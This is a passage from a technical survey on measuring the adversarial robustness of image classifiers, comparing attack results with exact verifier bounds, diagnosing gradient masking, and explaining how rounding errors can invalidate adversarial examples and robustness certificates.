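Some researchers have compared attacks with exact results by distance instead. They divide the length of the smallest adversarial perturbation the attack found by the true minimum. This ratio is a finer measure than a count of misses, because an attack can come very close to the minimum and still miss at a particular ε.

Carlini, Katz and colleagues made one of the first such comparisons in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017). Their MNIST network had three layers of 24 hidden units and classified 97% of images correctly. For ten images, they ran the Carlini-Wagner attack towards each of the nine wrong classes, then used Reluplex, a complete verifier, to find the true minimum distance to within 0.001. Under the ℓ∞ norm, only 38 of the 90 searches finished. In those, the attack's distances were on average within 11.6% of the minimum. For a second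 network of the same design, trained on adversarial examples, 81 searches finished and the average was again 11.6%.

The 38 finished searches are not typical of the 90. The attack's average distance was 0.042 for those 38 and 0.063 for all 90, so the verifier mostly finished the cases where an error was close by. For the unfinished searches, Carlini and colleagues used the shortest distance found before time ran out, which may still be too long. Their average of 6.0% for all 90 searches on the first network is therefore a lower bound.

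Many individual cases were much worse than the averages, with the true distance 30% or 40% shorter than the distance the attack found. For a digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, the gap ranged from 21% to 47%, depending on the target class. When the attack did badly for one target, it tended to do badly for the others too. An evaluator who tries all nine targets is therefore less likely to find that a good result for one makes up for a poor result for another.

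The attack measured the relative improvement from adversarial training more accurately than the distances themselves. In 35 cases with exact answers for both networks, adversarial training raised the average minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The average distance found by the attack rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3.

Marro and Lombardi repeated the exercise on a much larger scale and released the results as the UG100 dataset. They used about 2,250 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each dataset they trained three small architectures in three ways, giving 18 networks of about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. On every image they ran seven attacks under the ℓ∞ norm, one of them random noise, and kept the shortest distance found. They then looked for the true minimum with the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, allowing up to two hours per image in the main runs.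 The work took about 45,000 processor-core hours.

The pooled distances were on average 4.1% too long on MNIST and 2.2% too long on CIFAR-10. No single attack came near that on both datasets:

| Attack | MNIST: average excess distance | CIFAR-10: average excess distance |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| Basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD | 10.9% | 20.0% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
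| Carlini-Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| Brendel-Bethge, which works along a class boundary | 18.5% | 509% |
| One gradient step | 44.4% | 31.8% |
| Random noise | 414% | 1,207% |
| All seven, shortest distance per image | 4.1% | 2.2% |

How well an attack does alone is a poor guide to how much it adds to a pool of attacks. On MNIST, Brendel-Bethge had nearly twice the average error of PGD. Yet removing Brendel-Bethge raised the pool's error from 4.1% to 6.8%, while removing PGD raised it only to 4.3%. An attack related to PGD was still in the pool and found much the same examples.

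More computation helped less than a greater variety of attacks. Marro and Lombardi ran the pool again with lighter parameters, typically 200 steps per run instead of thousands. The pool's average error rose to 4.7% on MNIST and fell to 2.0% on CIFAR-10. The error of the Brendel-Bethge attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 509% to 51%, probably because the longer runs used a step size a hundred times smaller.

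The pool's error also varied between networks, from 0.3% to 8.8%. For all six designs, it was larger after adversarial training than after ordinary training. The smallest fully measured increase was from 2.1% to 3.1%, for a CIFAR-10 design. For one MNIST design, the error rose from 4.5% to 8.8%. Evaluators mostly attack networks trained to be robust, so the higher figures are more relevant.

Marro and Lombardi left out the images for which the solver did not prove a minimum, on average 12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10. For one CIFAR-10 network they left out 44%. If attacks do worse on images that are hard to verify, the published average errors are too low. Two results suggest that the effect is not very large. The solver finished every image for one CIFAR-10 design, and the pool's errors there were 2.1%, 3.1% and 2.4%, close to the overall average. It also finished 97% of the images for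 the MNIST network with the 8.8% error. But both designs are very small, and the solver failed most often on larger ones.

### From a distance error to an accuracy error

An average error of 4% in distance sounds much better than missing 11% of the vulnerable images, but the same attack can produce both figures. Write d_A(x) for the shortest distance at which the attack found an error, which is never less than the minimum adversarial distortion d\*(x). Just as an image is robust at ε if d\*(x) > ε, it survives the attack if d_A(x) > ε. So

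attack accuracy − robust accuracy = share of images with d\*(x) ≤ ε < d_A(x)

When an attack overestimates the distance to the nearest adversarial example, the error affects measured robust accuracy only if the true distance is within ε and the reported distance is beyond it. At ε = 0.1, an image with a true distance of 0.05 and a reported distance of 0.08 is still correctly counted as non-robust. An image with a true distance of 0.099 and a reported distance of 0.101 is wrongly counted as robust, even though the attack was off by only 0.002.

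Suppose the attack overestimates every distance by the same fraction r. The misses are then the images whose true distance lies between ε/(1 + r) and ε, a band of width

rε/(1 + r)

With ε = 0.1 and r = 0.04, the band runs from about 0.0962 to 0.1. If each 0.01 of distance near ε contains the nearest errors of 3% of the images, the band contains those of about 1.2%, and the attack overstates robust accuracy by about 1.2 points. The accuracy it reports for ε = 0.1 is the robust accuracy at about ε = 0.096.

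If 10% of the test images are vulnerable at ε = 0.1, those 1.2 points are 12% of the vulnerable images. The band is just below ε, where Tjeng and colleagues also found PGD's misses.

With the same assumed 3%, the 11.0% error of PGD alone on MNIST would overstate robust accuracy by 3.0 points, and the pool's 8.8% error on its worst network would overstate it by 2.4. The overstatement is proportional to the number of images whose nearest adversarial example is at a distance close to ε. At an ε where most images are either clearly robust or easily broken, even an imprecise attack gives nearly the right accuracy.

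The relative error of real attacks varies from image to image. Suppose the 4% average comes from a tenth of the images, each with an error of 40%, while the rest are exact. For the affected images, the band stretches from 0.071 to 0.1 and contains 8.6% of them, so the overstatement is 0.86 points instead of 1.2. At a given average error, uneven errors produce a somewhat smaller overstatement, as long as the images are evenly spread over the band and the size of the error is unrelated to the true distance. If the large errors fall mainly on images near ε, the overstatement is larger.

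One relation holds without any of these assumptions. For any set of distances, the average is equal to the area under the curve that shows what share of images lies beyond each ε. Therefore

average of d_A − average of d\* = area between the attack-accuracy curve and the robust-accuracy curve

Suppose the true distances average 0.100, those found by the attack average 0.104, and none is above 0.2. The area between the two robust accuracy curves is then 0.004, so over the range from 0 to 0.2 the attack overstates robust accuracy by an average of 0.004/0.2, or 2 percentage points. The overstatement is zero at both ends of the range, so it exceeds 2 points somewhere in between.

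Absolute errors can also mislead. For 98.4% of the CIFAR-10 images, Marro and Lombardi's pool of attacks came within 1/255 of the true minimum. An error of 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image, is small when ε = 8/255 but is half of ε when ε = 2/255, a common choice for certified networks.

A distance error can also be corrected statistically. The pool's distances tracked the true ones closely, so Marro and Lombardi fitted a line that turns an attack's distance into a cautious estimate, set so that only 1% of true distances should fall below it. On images held back from the fit, the actual share was between 0.9% and 1.3% in 35 of 36 tests, and 4.1% in the other. The estimate is an approximate lower bound for each image, but fitting the line requires exact distances on the same network for a sample of images. The images that the solver couldn't finish are a problem here too.

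### Newer networks and the 2026 competition

Exact results on full test sets are still rare for larger networks, so the recent record consists mostly of intervals between an attack and a verifier. Many of these come from certified training, which prepares a network for verification. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, describe a simple form of it that adds up two losses:

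(1 − α) · loss on an attack's example + α · loss computed from interval bounds

The network is hard to verify when α is near 0 and easy to verify, but less accurate, when α is near 1. The gap between attack accuracy and certified accuracy therefore depends on α and the verifier, as well as on how many errors the attack missed. This gap is an upper bound on the number of missed errors and may be much larger than that number.

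Some published gaps between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy do not bound the robust accuracy of any single network. To illustrate the state of the field, De Palma and colleagues mention an ImageNet accuracy of 57.70% under attack and a best certified accuracy of 9.54%. The first is for ε = 4/255, and the second is for ε = 1/255 with a different network and a version of the dataset with smaller images. The 48-point difference therefore does not measure how often any attack missed.

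When both figures come from the same network, the limit on misses can be as tight as 1.2 points, as it was for the adversarially trained network certified with a semidefinite method. It can also be as loose as 14.3 points, the share that timeouts left undecided for the wide CIFAR-10 network in the 2026 competition report by Ladner and colleagues.

The competition's totals also give a lower bound on the number of misses. SuperSimple, which used PGD and fast bounds, found 1,007 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 1,182, so SuperSimple missed at least 175 (15%) of the errors that α,β-CROWN found. This figure is rough because the hardware differed and the problems were mixed, but it is close to several of the miss rates measured on MNIST years earlier.

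The vision-transformer problems test a stronger attack, because their proposers filtered the images with a PGD search that used 1,000 restarts. If that search had missed many errors, a complete verifier should find some among the 200 problems that remained. α,β-CROWN settled 123 of those problems and found no errors in them.

Those 123 are the problems that were easiest for the verifier to prove, and a missed error would most likely be among the 77 it left undecided. If the 123 were instead a random sample of the 200, they would put the miss rate among the survivors below about 2.4% with 95% confidence.

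## Why attacks miss and how to notice it

A gradient attack can miss an adversarial example in two ways. It can stop at a local maximum of the loss where the classifier is still correct, even though the classifier makes an error at a higher maximum elsewhere in S(x). It can also fail to find a useful direction because the gradients are zero, wrong or mostly noise. Local maxima often inflate robust accuracy by only a few percentage points, but useless gradients can make a network with no robustness look robust.

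### One image that PGD could not break

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* reports a case in which PGD missed an adversarial example. The network was trained with interval bounds, and the input was the 1,365th MNIST test image, a handwritten eight, with ε = 0.1. PGD ran 200 steps from each of ten random starts, but the network still classified the worst image PGD found as an eight. A mixed-integer solver then found an image in the same perturbation set that the network classified as a two.

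The paper plots the loss over a flat plane through the original image, the worst image PGD found and the one the solver found. Seen from above, PGD's image lies to the right of the original and the solver's lies below it. Misclassified images fill only a corner of the allowed region, and over much of that region the gradient points right, towards PGD's image, rather than down towards them.

With a fixed step size, PGD can keep stepping over a sharp peak in the loss and miss the misclassified inputs around it. Suppose one pixel may change by up to 0.1, the loss peaks at a change of 0.075, and the classifier is wrong only between 0.07 and 0.08. With a step size of 0.03, PGD moves from 0 to 0.03, 0.06 and 0.09. The slope is reversed at 0.09, so PGD steps back to 0.06 and alternates between the two values until the run ends. With half the step size, it would reach 0.075 and find the error.

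APGD shrinks its steps this way automatically. Smaller steps don't help if the gradient points towards the wrong peak, as in the earlier one-dimensional example. The attack then needs a different starting point, loss or target class. The plot is a two-dimensional slice of a 784-dimensional space, so it makes these two explanations plausible but doesn't show the path PGD took.

Misses of this kind affect a minority of images. On the MNIST network where Croce and Hein found the Carlini-Wagner distances to be 3% too long on average, the attack came close to the minimum distance for about 70% of the 50 test images. Its distances for the other images were clearly too long, by up to 45%.

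### When the gradient is no guide

Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, identified three reasons why attacks overstate the robust accuracy of ordinarily trained networks with no built-in defense, and proposed a correction for each.

One cause is the zero-loss problem described earlier, in which very large scores make the cross-entropy loss and its gradient round to zero. Training alone can make the scores this large, because the weights can keep growing unless the developer penalises large ones.

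Lee and Chandrakasan correct the attack by aiming it at the second most likely class. That class has a tiny probability, so its loss is large and has a usable gradient. On one CIFAR-10 network at ε = 4/255, the correction lowered accuracy under PGD from 6.26% to 0.10%. On a larger network for TinyImageNet, it lowered accuracy under a single gradient step of size ε from 19.78% to 3.36%.

Errors of this size can reverse a conclusion about network design. Under uncorrected PGD with ℓ2 perturbations, a CIFAR-10 network looked 10.14 points more robust than one of the same design that was a sixteenth as wide. Correcting the attack cut the difference to 0.41 points. In another experiment, removing weights from a network seemed to lower its robustness by more than 25 points, but the drop was less than one point under the corrected attack. The drop had looked larger because zero loss weakened the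 uncorrected attack more on the original network than on the pruned ones.

Attacks can also miss because the network is not differentiable everywhere. A gradient describes the network only for the current set of active ReLUs, so it no longer applies after a step that switches some of them on or off. The same happens with max pooling when a step changes which of the pooled values is largest. On one CIFAR-10 network, a single step of 8/255 switched 7.73% of the ReLUs and 20.60% of the pooling units.

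The correction keeps the real network for computing scores but replaces each ReLU with a smooth curve when computing gradients. It usually changed accuracy under PGD by about a percentage point or less, since PGD takes small steps that switch few ReLUs on or off. It had a larger effect on the single-step attack, lowering one network's accuracy on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, from 49.74% to 39.69%.

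An attack can miss on some networks just because it takes too few steps. Lee and Chandrakasan trained a CIFAR-10 network with an increasingly heavy penalty on large weights, and it kept 7.11% accuracy under a five-step PGD attack, compared with 0.12% for a network without the penalty. After 100 steps, the penalized network's accuracy was below 0.1%. Starting PGD in a direction where the gradient changes quickly reduced its five-step accuracy to between 3.60% and 4.82%, with the same number of gradient computations.

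Gradients can also vanish when they are backpropagated through a very long computation. Suppose a defence cleans up each image by running a network 150 times in a row, and each run halves the gradient. The attack multiplies 150 factors of one half, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds the product to zero.

To see how much of the gap between attacks and verifiers these problems explain, Lee and Chandrakasan attacked four networks trained against Wong and Kolter's bound. They compared the results with verified lower bounds from the mixed-integer method of Tjeng and colleagues:

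| Network | Verified lower bound | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under corrected PGD | Remaining gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.4 | 52.40% | 54.96% | 54.09% | 1.69 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 75.81% | 78.96% | 77.35% | 1.54 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 49.80% | 51.76% | 51.18% | 1.38 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 22.40% | 23.49% | 22.86% | 0.46 |

The corrections lowered attack accuracy by 0.58 to 1.61 points and closed 30% to 58% of each gap. Smoothing the gradients helped most on MNIST, and avoiding zero loss helped most on CIFAR-10. The bound in the top row is exact, so the corrected attack still missed errors for 1.69% of the test images there. Both attacks had small budgets, with five starts and a total of 50 gradient computations on MNIST or 10 on CIFAR-10, so some of the remaining misses may come from short runs rather than a further fault in the gradients.

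### Gradient masking in published defences

The largest overstatements of robust accuracy come from defences that disrupt gradients. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from the 2018 machine-learning conference ICLR. All nine were claimed to be robust against an attacker with full access to the network, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that results from how a defence is built.

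Some defences shatter the gradient by including a step that has no useful slope. If a defence rounds every pixel to one of 16 levels, for example, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, as it is in a binarized network. But rounding barely changes the image, so the attack can keep the rounding when it computes the scores and ignore it when it computes the gradient. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation. Replacing such a step in both computations worked far less well, or not at all.

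Other defences add randomness, for example by randomly resizing the image before classifying it, so each gradient reflects one random draw. Suppose a pixel's true gradient is 1 and each draw adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 4. A single draw gives the right sign only 60% of the time, while the average of 100 draws gives it 99% of the time. The attack therefore averages the gradient over many draws at each step.

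Some defences clean up the image in a long loop, which can make gradients vanish or explode. Athalye and colleagues avoid differentiating through this loop by writing the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the clean-up leaves unchanged, and searching over z instead.

These attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. Four of the seven fell to 0% accuracy and the other three to 5%, 9% and 55%. Where developers had combined a defence with adversarial training, these figures are for the defence without it. The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and they kept 47% and 15% accuracy at different values of ε.

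PGD can also overstate the robustness of a defence that has no rounding, randomness or long loop. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed training a network to give similar scores to pairs of images. Pairing each clean image with its adversarial version raised ImageNet accuracy under PGD from 1.5% to 27.9%. The paper also proposed variants that need less computation because they use no adversarial examples, including clean logit pairing, which pairs clean images with each other, and logit squeezing, which keeps the scores small.

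In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained their own networks with these methods and attacked them with increasing effort. The MNIST results below are for ε = 0.3 and 1,000 random test images. The short PGD attack took 40 steps of 0.01, and the long one took 200 steps of about 0.2. The SPSA attack estimates slopes from the scores at random nearby points.

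| Training | Short PGD, 1 start | SPSA, 1 start | Long PGD, 1 start | Long PGD, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 54.1% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 44.8% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| On PGD examples | 95.2% | 92.9% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| On PGD examples, with adversarial logit pairing | 96.6% | 95.7% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

Short PGD overstated the robust accuracy of the logit-squeezing network by at least 65.6 points, even though the gradients were not zero. Plots of the loss around an image show many local maxima, so most runs climbed toward one where the network still classified the image correctly. Such maxima alone can therefore cause a large overstatement, and an evaluator can't infer why an attack misses from how often it misses.

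The network trained on PGD examples also lost 7.2 points of accuracy between the weakest and the strongest attack. Adding adversarial logit pairing raised its measured accuracy by 1.4 points under short PGD but lowered it by 2.3 points under the strongest attack. A 2.3-point drop on only 1,000 images is weak evidence that pairing does harm. When only half of the training images were adversarial, the network with pairing stayed ahead, with 89.9% against 88.2% without it.

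Mosbach and colleagues put more effort into attacking a logit-squeezing network on CIFAR-10 and lowered its accuracy from 27.0% to 1.7%. They also attacked a TinyImageNet network released by Kannan and colleagues, and its accuracy fell from 31.8% to 3.6%. They cite a separate study by Engstrom and colleagues that reduced the accuracy of a network trained on the full ImageNet to 0.6%.

### Tests for a failing attack

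An evaluator without a complete verifier can still look for results that a working attack should not produce. Athalye and colleagues list five such signs:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the network's gradients does better than one that uses them.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
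- A larger ε does not raise the attack's success rate.

Any of them is good evidence that the gradient attack is missing errors. Their absence proves much less.

Attack failures are easiest to notice at large ε, where the evaluator can work out the robust accuracy, or an upper bound on it, without an attack. With pixels between 0 and 1 and ε = 1 under the ℓ∞ norm, S(x) contains every valid image. Unless the classifier assigns them all to one class, some image in S(x) gets a wrong class, so robust accuracy is 0% and any image the attack fails to change to a wrong class is a miss. At ε = 0.5, every perturbation set contains the same uniform grey image. The classifier assigns that image to one class, so test images from all other classes are vulnerable. On a test set with ten equally common classes, robust accuracy therefore can't exceed 10%, and an attack that leaves 30% has missed errors for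 at least a fifth of the images.

An attack can pass this test and still fail at the ε of interest, where errors are rarer and harder to find. A steady fall in accuracy under attack as ε rises doesn't show that the attack is working either. On Jia and Rinard's large binarized MNIST network, accuracy under PGD fell as ε rose, although PGD was missing about two thirds or more of the vulnerable images.

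It is best to compare a gradient attack with a gradient-free one image by image. A single valid adversarial example from the gradient-free attack on an image that survived PGD proves that PGD missed one, even if PGD broke more images overall. In the logit-squeezing results above, robust accuracy was 54.1% under the gradient-free attack SPSA and 70.6% under PGD, a clear warning that PGD's figure was too high. SPSA's figure was still at least 49 points too high, so it wasn't a usable bound.

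Comparing PGD with a one-step attack is a less sensitive check. In Lee and Chandrakasan's tests on eight ordinary networks, PGD was more effective than the one-step attack on every network, as it should be, even though zero loss was inflating the accuracy under PGD on most of them. They saw another of the five signs on one of the networks, where examples made without its gradients were more effective than those made with them.

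Random sampling can expose a badly broken gradient attack, but it rarely finds small regions of errors. Athalye and colleagues suggest sampling 100,000 points or more, but in the three-input version of the earlier one-dimensional example, 100,000 random points have only a 3% chance of including an error.

The most generally useful test is to add steps or restarts and see whether accuracy falls further, as described earlier, although a levelling-off can mislead. Mosbach and colleagues recommend trying a grid of step sizes and run lengths before adding restarts, because the usual settings can work poorly on a given network.

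The record of a failed run can suggest what to change. Gradients that are exactly zero suggest that the loss is zero or that some operation has no slope. An attack whose loss is still rising at the last step needs a longer run, and one whose loss jumps up and down needs smaller steps. If different starts end at very different losses, more restarts are likely to help. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final losses of 10,000 starts for individual MNIST images and found that only a few starts succeeded on some of them.

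The cross-entropy loss at a point can show whether the classifier is wrong there. With ten classes, a loss above −ln 0.1, or about 2.30, means that the correct class has a probability below 0.1. The other nine share more than 0.9, so at least one of them has a higher probability and the classifier is wrong. If the loss is below ln 2, or about 0.69, the correct class has more than half the probability and the classifier is right. So if the final loss is 2.5 for an image counted as surviving the attack, the evaluation code probably has a bug.

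*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* describes a way to test the attack itself by slightly modifying the network so that every test image is certain to have an adversarial example. If the attack can't find these examples, it is too weak for that network, and its failure on the original network is poor evidence of robustness.

Success is harder to interpret, because a planted example may be easier to find than a natural one. If random sampling also finds most of the planted examples, the evaluator learns little about the attack. Even if the planted examples are well hidden, an attack that finds 95 of 100 may miss more or less than 5% of the natural errors. An evaluator who has a complete verifier can use natural errors instead, by running the attack on images for which a solver has found an adversarial example that PGD missed, such as the 1,365th MNIST digit.

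Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five signs don't cover every form of gradient obfuscation, so checking for them can't establish whether a defence depends on it. They object that researchers have sometimes treated the signs as a complete test, particularly for defences that inject random noise into the network. Athalye and colleagues had also warned that the signs might not fit all cases.

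### Letting bounds guide the attack

Gradient-based attacks miss some errors even after every correction to the gradient, because no slope in the searched area leads to them. An attack on a ReLU network can instead search the regions in which the network is linear. A solver can find the nearest error within any one region exactly, but choosing which regions to search is difficult.

Croce and Hein choose which regions to search largely at random. Their attack starts from an adversarial example found by DeepFool, picks random points around the original image and around the best examples so far, and solves the problem in the region around each point. With the settings they used, it checks at most 1,531 regions per image. It found the true minimum distance for all 50 MNIST images on two small networks, in about two seconds per image or less. Their own version of the exact solver took more than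 1,000 seconds.

Choosing regions at random worked less well on a larger network, which was adversarially trained and had 1,024 hidden units. For 79 images, the Carlini-Wagner attack had found an adversarial example at least 5% closer to the original image than Croce and Hein's attack had. After seven runs of the region search, each starting from the previous result, Croce and Hein's attack had found a closer example than Carlini-Wagner for only 24 of the 79.

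*A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents BaB-Attack, which combines two searches and uses a verifier's bounds to choose where to look. An attack needs to find only one error, so it can concentrate on a few promising branches of the search tree, whereas a verifier has to rule out errors in every part of the perturbation set and so spreads its effort across the tree.

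1. It starts with PGD and keeps a pool of the images with the smallest positive margins, which are the closest to being errors.
2. Working down from the whole perturbation set, it fixes several ReLUs as on or off in every combination and computes a lower bound on the margin for each combination. It discards those with positive bounds.
3. It samples some of the others, favouring those with the lowest bounds, and splits them further. For example, if three branches have bounds of −5, −1 and 0.3, the default settings give the first a 60% chance of being the next pick, the second 40% and the third none.
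4. In the chosen branches, it also fixes ReLUs that have the same state in nearly all the pooled images. A mixed-integer solver then searches the much smaller problem that remains.
5. At the same time, it works outwards from individual images in the pool. It keeps most ReLUs in their current state, frees those on which the pooled images disagree, and lets the solver look for a lower margin. Any improved image goes back into the pool.

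The evaluation covered all 10,000 test images for each of eight networks. Zhang and colleagues first ran AutoAttack and two targeted PGD attacks, each with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts, and then the α,β-CROWN verifier. This left some images with neither an error nor a proof. They gave BaB-Attack and an ordinary mixed-integer solver up to an hour on each:

| Network | ε | Images left open | Broken by the solver | Broken by BaB-Attack | Vulnerable images missed by the earlier attacks |
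|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, MNIST | 0.3 | 47 | 20 | 20 | 1.3–2.9% |
| B, MNIST | 0.3 | 616 | 20 | 32 | 1.4–21% |
| C, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 151 | 3 | 3 | 0.2–8% |
| D, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 265 | 1 | 1 | 0.1–14% |
| E, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 914 | 3 | 6 | 0.3–31% |
| F, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 1,207 | 9 | 26 | 0.6–22% |
| G, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 0 | not run | not run | 0% |
| H, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 1 | not run | not run | 0–0.2% |

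The last column is calculated from the published counts. The lower end of each range includes only the errors that BaB-Attack found, and the upper end is the value if every open image is vulnerable.

BaB-Attack broke 88 of the 3,200 images left open on networks A to F, compared with 56 for the solver. This lowered attack accuracy by 0.01 to 0.32 points per network, a small practical gain over a very strong set of attacks. Attacks that search among images directly broke far fewer of the same 3,200. Square Attack with extra steps broke seven, and a version of AutoAttack that uses more computation broke two.

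Networks G and H, from the study by Tjeng and colleagues, show how much the choice of attack matters. The study's PGD attack left 51.77% accuracy on G, while the stronger attacks and the verifier both give 50.15%. On H, the PGD attack left 23.48%, and the robust accuracy is 22.43% or 22.44%. Many of the misses on these networks therefore came from a weak search, not from errors that gradients can't reach. However, both networks were trained to be verifiable, while the other six were trained adversarially. Given the wide ranges in the table, attacks could have missed many more errors on those six.

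Tests with parts of the program removed suggest that PGD often came close to an error without reaching it. On network B, the downward search broke four images when it chose branches at random and six when bounds guided the choice. Adding the search around pooled images raised the total to 31. The solver could reach these errors by switching a limited set of ReLUs, but running PGD again from the same pooled images did not help.

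BaB-Attack took an average of 36 to 167 seconds per image it successfully attacked, depending on the network. An evaluator would therefore run it only after faster attacks and a verifier have resolved most of the test images. Zhang and colleagues report in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks* that α,β-CROWN now includes BaB-Attack, so users can run the attack and the verifier in one program. The attack needs bounds tight enough to rule out branches, and its developers do not intend it for large vision models that current verifiers can't handle.

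## Invalid adversarial examples and unsound certificates

Invalid adversarial examples can make the upper bound too low, and false certificates can make the lower bound too high. Either error can put the true robust accuracy outside the reported interval. Ordinary rounding errors probably affect very few images in a test set, but a bug in the verifier, or a network built to exploit the verifier's weaknesses, can make every certificate false.

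### Checking an adversarial example

An evaluator should save every adversarial example and check its distance, pixel values and class with a program that shares no code with the attack.

A mistake in units can invalidate every adversarial example. Preprocessing often divides pixel values by a standard deviation, say 0.25, so a change of 8/255 to a raw pixel becomes a change of 32/255 to the network's input. An attack that applies the 32/255 limit to raw pixels can change them by up to four times the allowed amount. The checker should therefore compare the original and adversarial images before preprocessing, in the units of the robustness claim.

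Rounding can also put an example slightly outside the set. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the distance check needs only one subtraction per pixel, so rounding errors don't accumulate. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, required their examples to pass this check in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. If adding ε to a pixel exceeded the allowed distance, they moved the pixel's limit back one representable number at a time until both checks passed.

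The ℓ2 norm sums hundreds of squares, so rounding errors can build up. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, trained 45 linear classifiers to tell pairs of MNIST digits apart. For a linear classifier, a formula gives the exact distance from an image to the nearest error, so no valid adversarial example can be closer. When they computed the length of each change to an image in the usual way, they found apparent adversarial examples within that distance for up to 23.24% of a classifier's test images. One had a computed length of 333.6087764918924 and a limit of 333.6087764918925, with pixels running from 0 to 255. When they used a guaranteed upper limit on the length instead, the highest rate was 0.16%, so most of the apparent examples had passed only because the length was rounded.

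Illegal pixel values are easy to find by checking the smallest and largest values in the altered image. Clipping them back into range changes the image, so the evaluator has to run the classifier again on the clipped image.

Ordinary image files store each pixel as one of 256 levels, and an attack usually returns values between those levels. If the robustness claim covers every real-valued image in the set, an adversarial example counts even if rounding it to 8 bits restores the correct class. If the claim covers only 8-bit images, the evaluator has to round the example, then check its distance and class again.

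Rounding to 8-bit values can move a pixel by up to half a level, which is a quarter of the allowed change at ε = 2/255. It can also take the pixel outside the allowed set. The usual MNIST limit of ε = 0.1 equals 25.5 levels, so a change of 25.5 levels has to be rounded down to 25, because 26 would exceed the limit. A certificate for the real-valued set also covers every 8-bit image in it, so rounding affects only the upper bound on robust accuracy.

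An attack on a classifier that uses random numbers can appear to succeed by chance. Suppose the classifier gives a wrong answer on 1% of random draws at every point, including the original image. An attack that tries 100 points and stops at the first wrong answer will appear to break about 63% of the images, although its changes have no effect. The evaluator should first define an error, for example as a wrong answer on more than half of all draws, and then test the attack's final point on fresh draws.

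Jin and colleagues tested randomized smoothing by trying 1,000 altered versions of each image and counting a success if the vote over noisy copies changed for any of them. At the highest noise level, the success rate was 21.11% with 100 copies per vote and 4.79% with 10,000. Using more copies makes the vote steadier but doesn't remove rounding errors from the certificate, so chance, rather than rounding errors, probably explains much of the higher figure. They acknowledge that they did not study how their success rates relate to the certificate's stated chance of failure.

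### The 2026 rule for counterexamples

When verifiers in the VNN-COMP competition contradict each other, the organisers have to decide which is right. A tool that claims a violation must supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on that input themselves instead of using the output the tool reported. A correct answer earns 10 points, and a wrong one, such as a refuted proof, loses 150.

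Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's limits by no more than a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this could make two contradictory answers both count as correct. Take an invented network with one input, a perturbation set of [−0.1, 0.1] and the margin

m(x) = 0.10005 − x

The smallest margin in the perturbation set is 0.00005, at x = 0.1, so a verifier that proves robustness is right. Suppose the organisers accept inputs up to 0.0001 outside the set. Another tool can then submit x = 0.1001, where the margin is −0.00005, and the organisers will accept it as a counterexample. Both results are correct, but the second is for a ​larger perturbation set, because the tolerance has enlarged it.

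In 2026, the input had to satisfy the specification exactly, which ruled out x = 0.1001. The organisers then computed the network's output with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. If the output also satisfied the specification exactly, the counterexample was correct and refuted any proof for the same problem. If the output satisfied the specification only to within 10⁻⁴, the tool still got full points, but its counterexample could not refute another tool's proof.

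In the example, a tool that submits x = 0.1 still scores, because the margin of 0.00005 is within the 10⁻⁴ tolerance. The organisers allow this because programs can round the same output differently, so a genuine error found by a tool may disappear when another program runs the network. Someone reporting robust accuracy has no reason to be so lenient. If an example counts as an error only because of the tolerance, the image is undecided unless a verifier has proved it robust.

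The rule makes the competition's decisions reproducible, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that it can't settle every borderline case. The reference program also rounds, so its output may differ from the exact result.

### Rounding errors in certificates

Verifiers usually treat a network as a formula over real numbers, but computers store most numbers only approximately. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near 10¹⁷ are 16 apart, so 10¹⁷ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁷. The result of a sum can then depend on its order:

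(10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷) + 1 = 1, but (10¹⁷ + 1) − 10¹⁷ = 0

Ordinary networks use much smaller numbers and have much smaller rounding errors. But the verifier's solver and the deployed network round differently, so a certificate can still be false if the smallest margin is close to zero and the verifier does not allow for rounding.

Jia and Rinard used these differences to find false certificates from the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. For each network, they started from 32 test images that the verifier had proved robust, and did the following:

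1. Darken the image until the verifier can only just prove it robust, so that making it very slightly darker would lose the proof.
2. Use the solver to find a point in the darkened image's perturbation set where the margin is almost zero.
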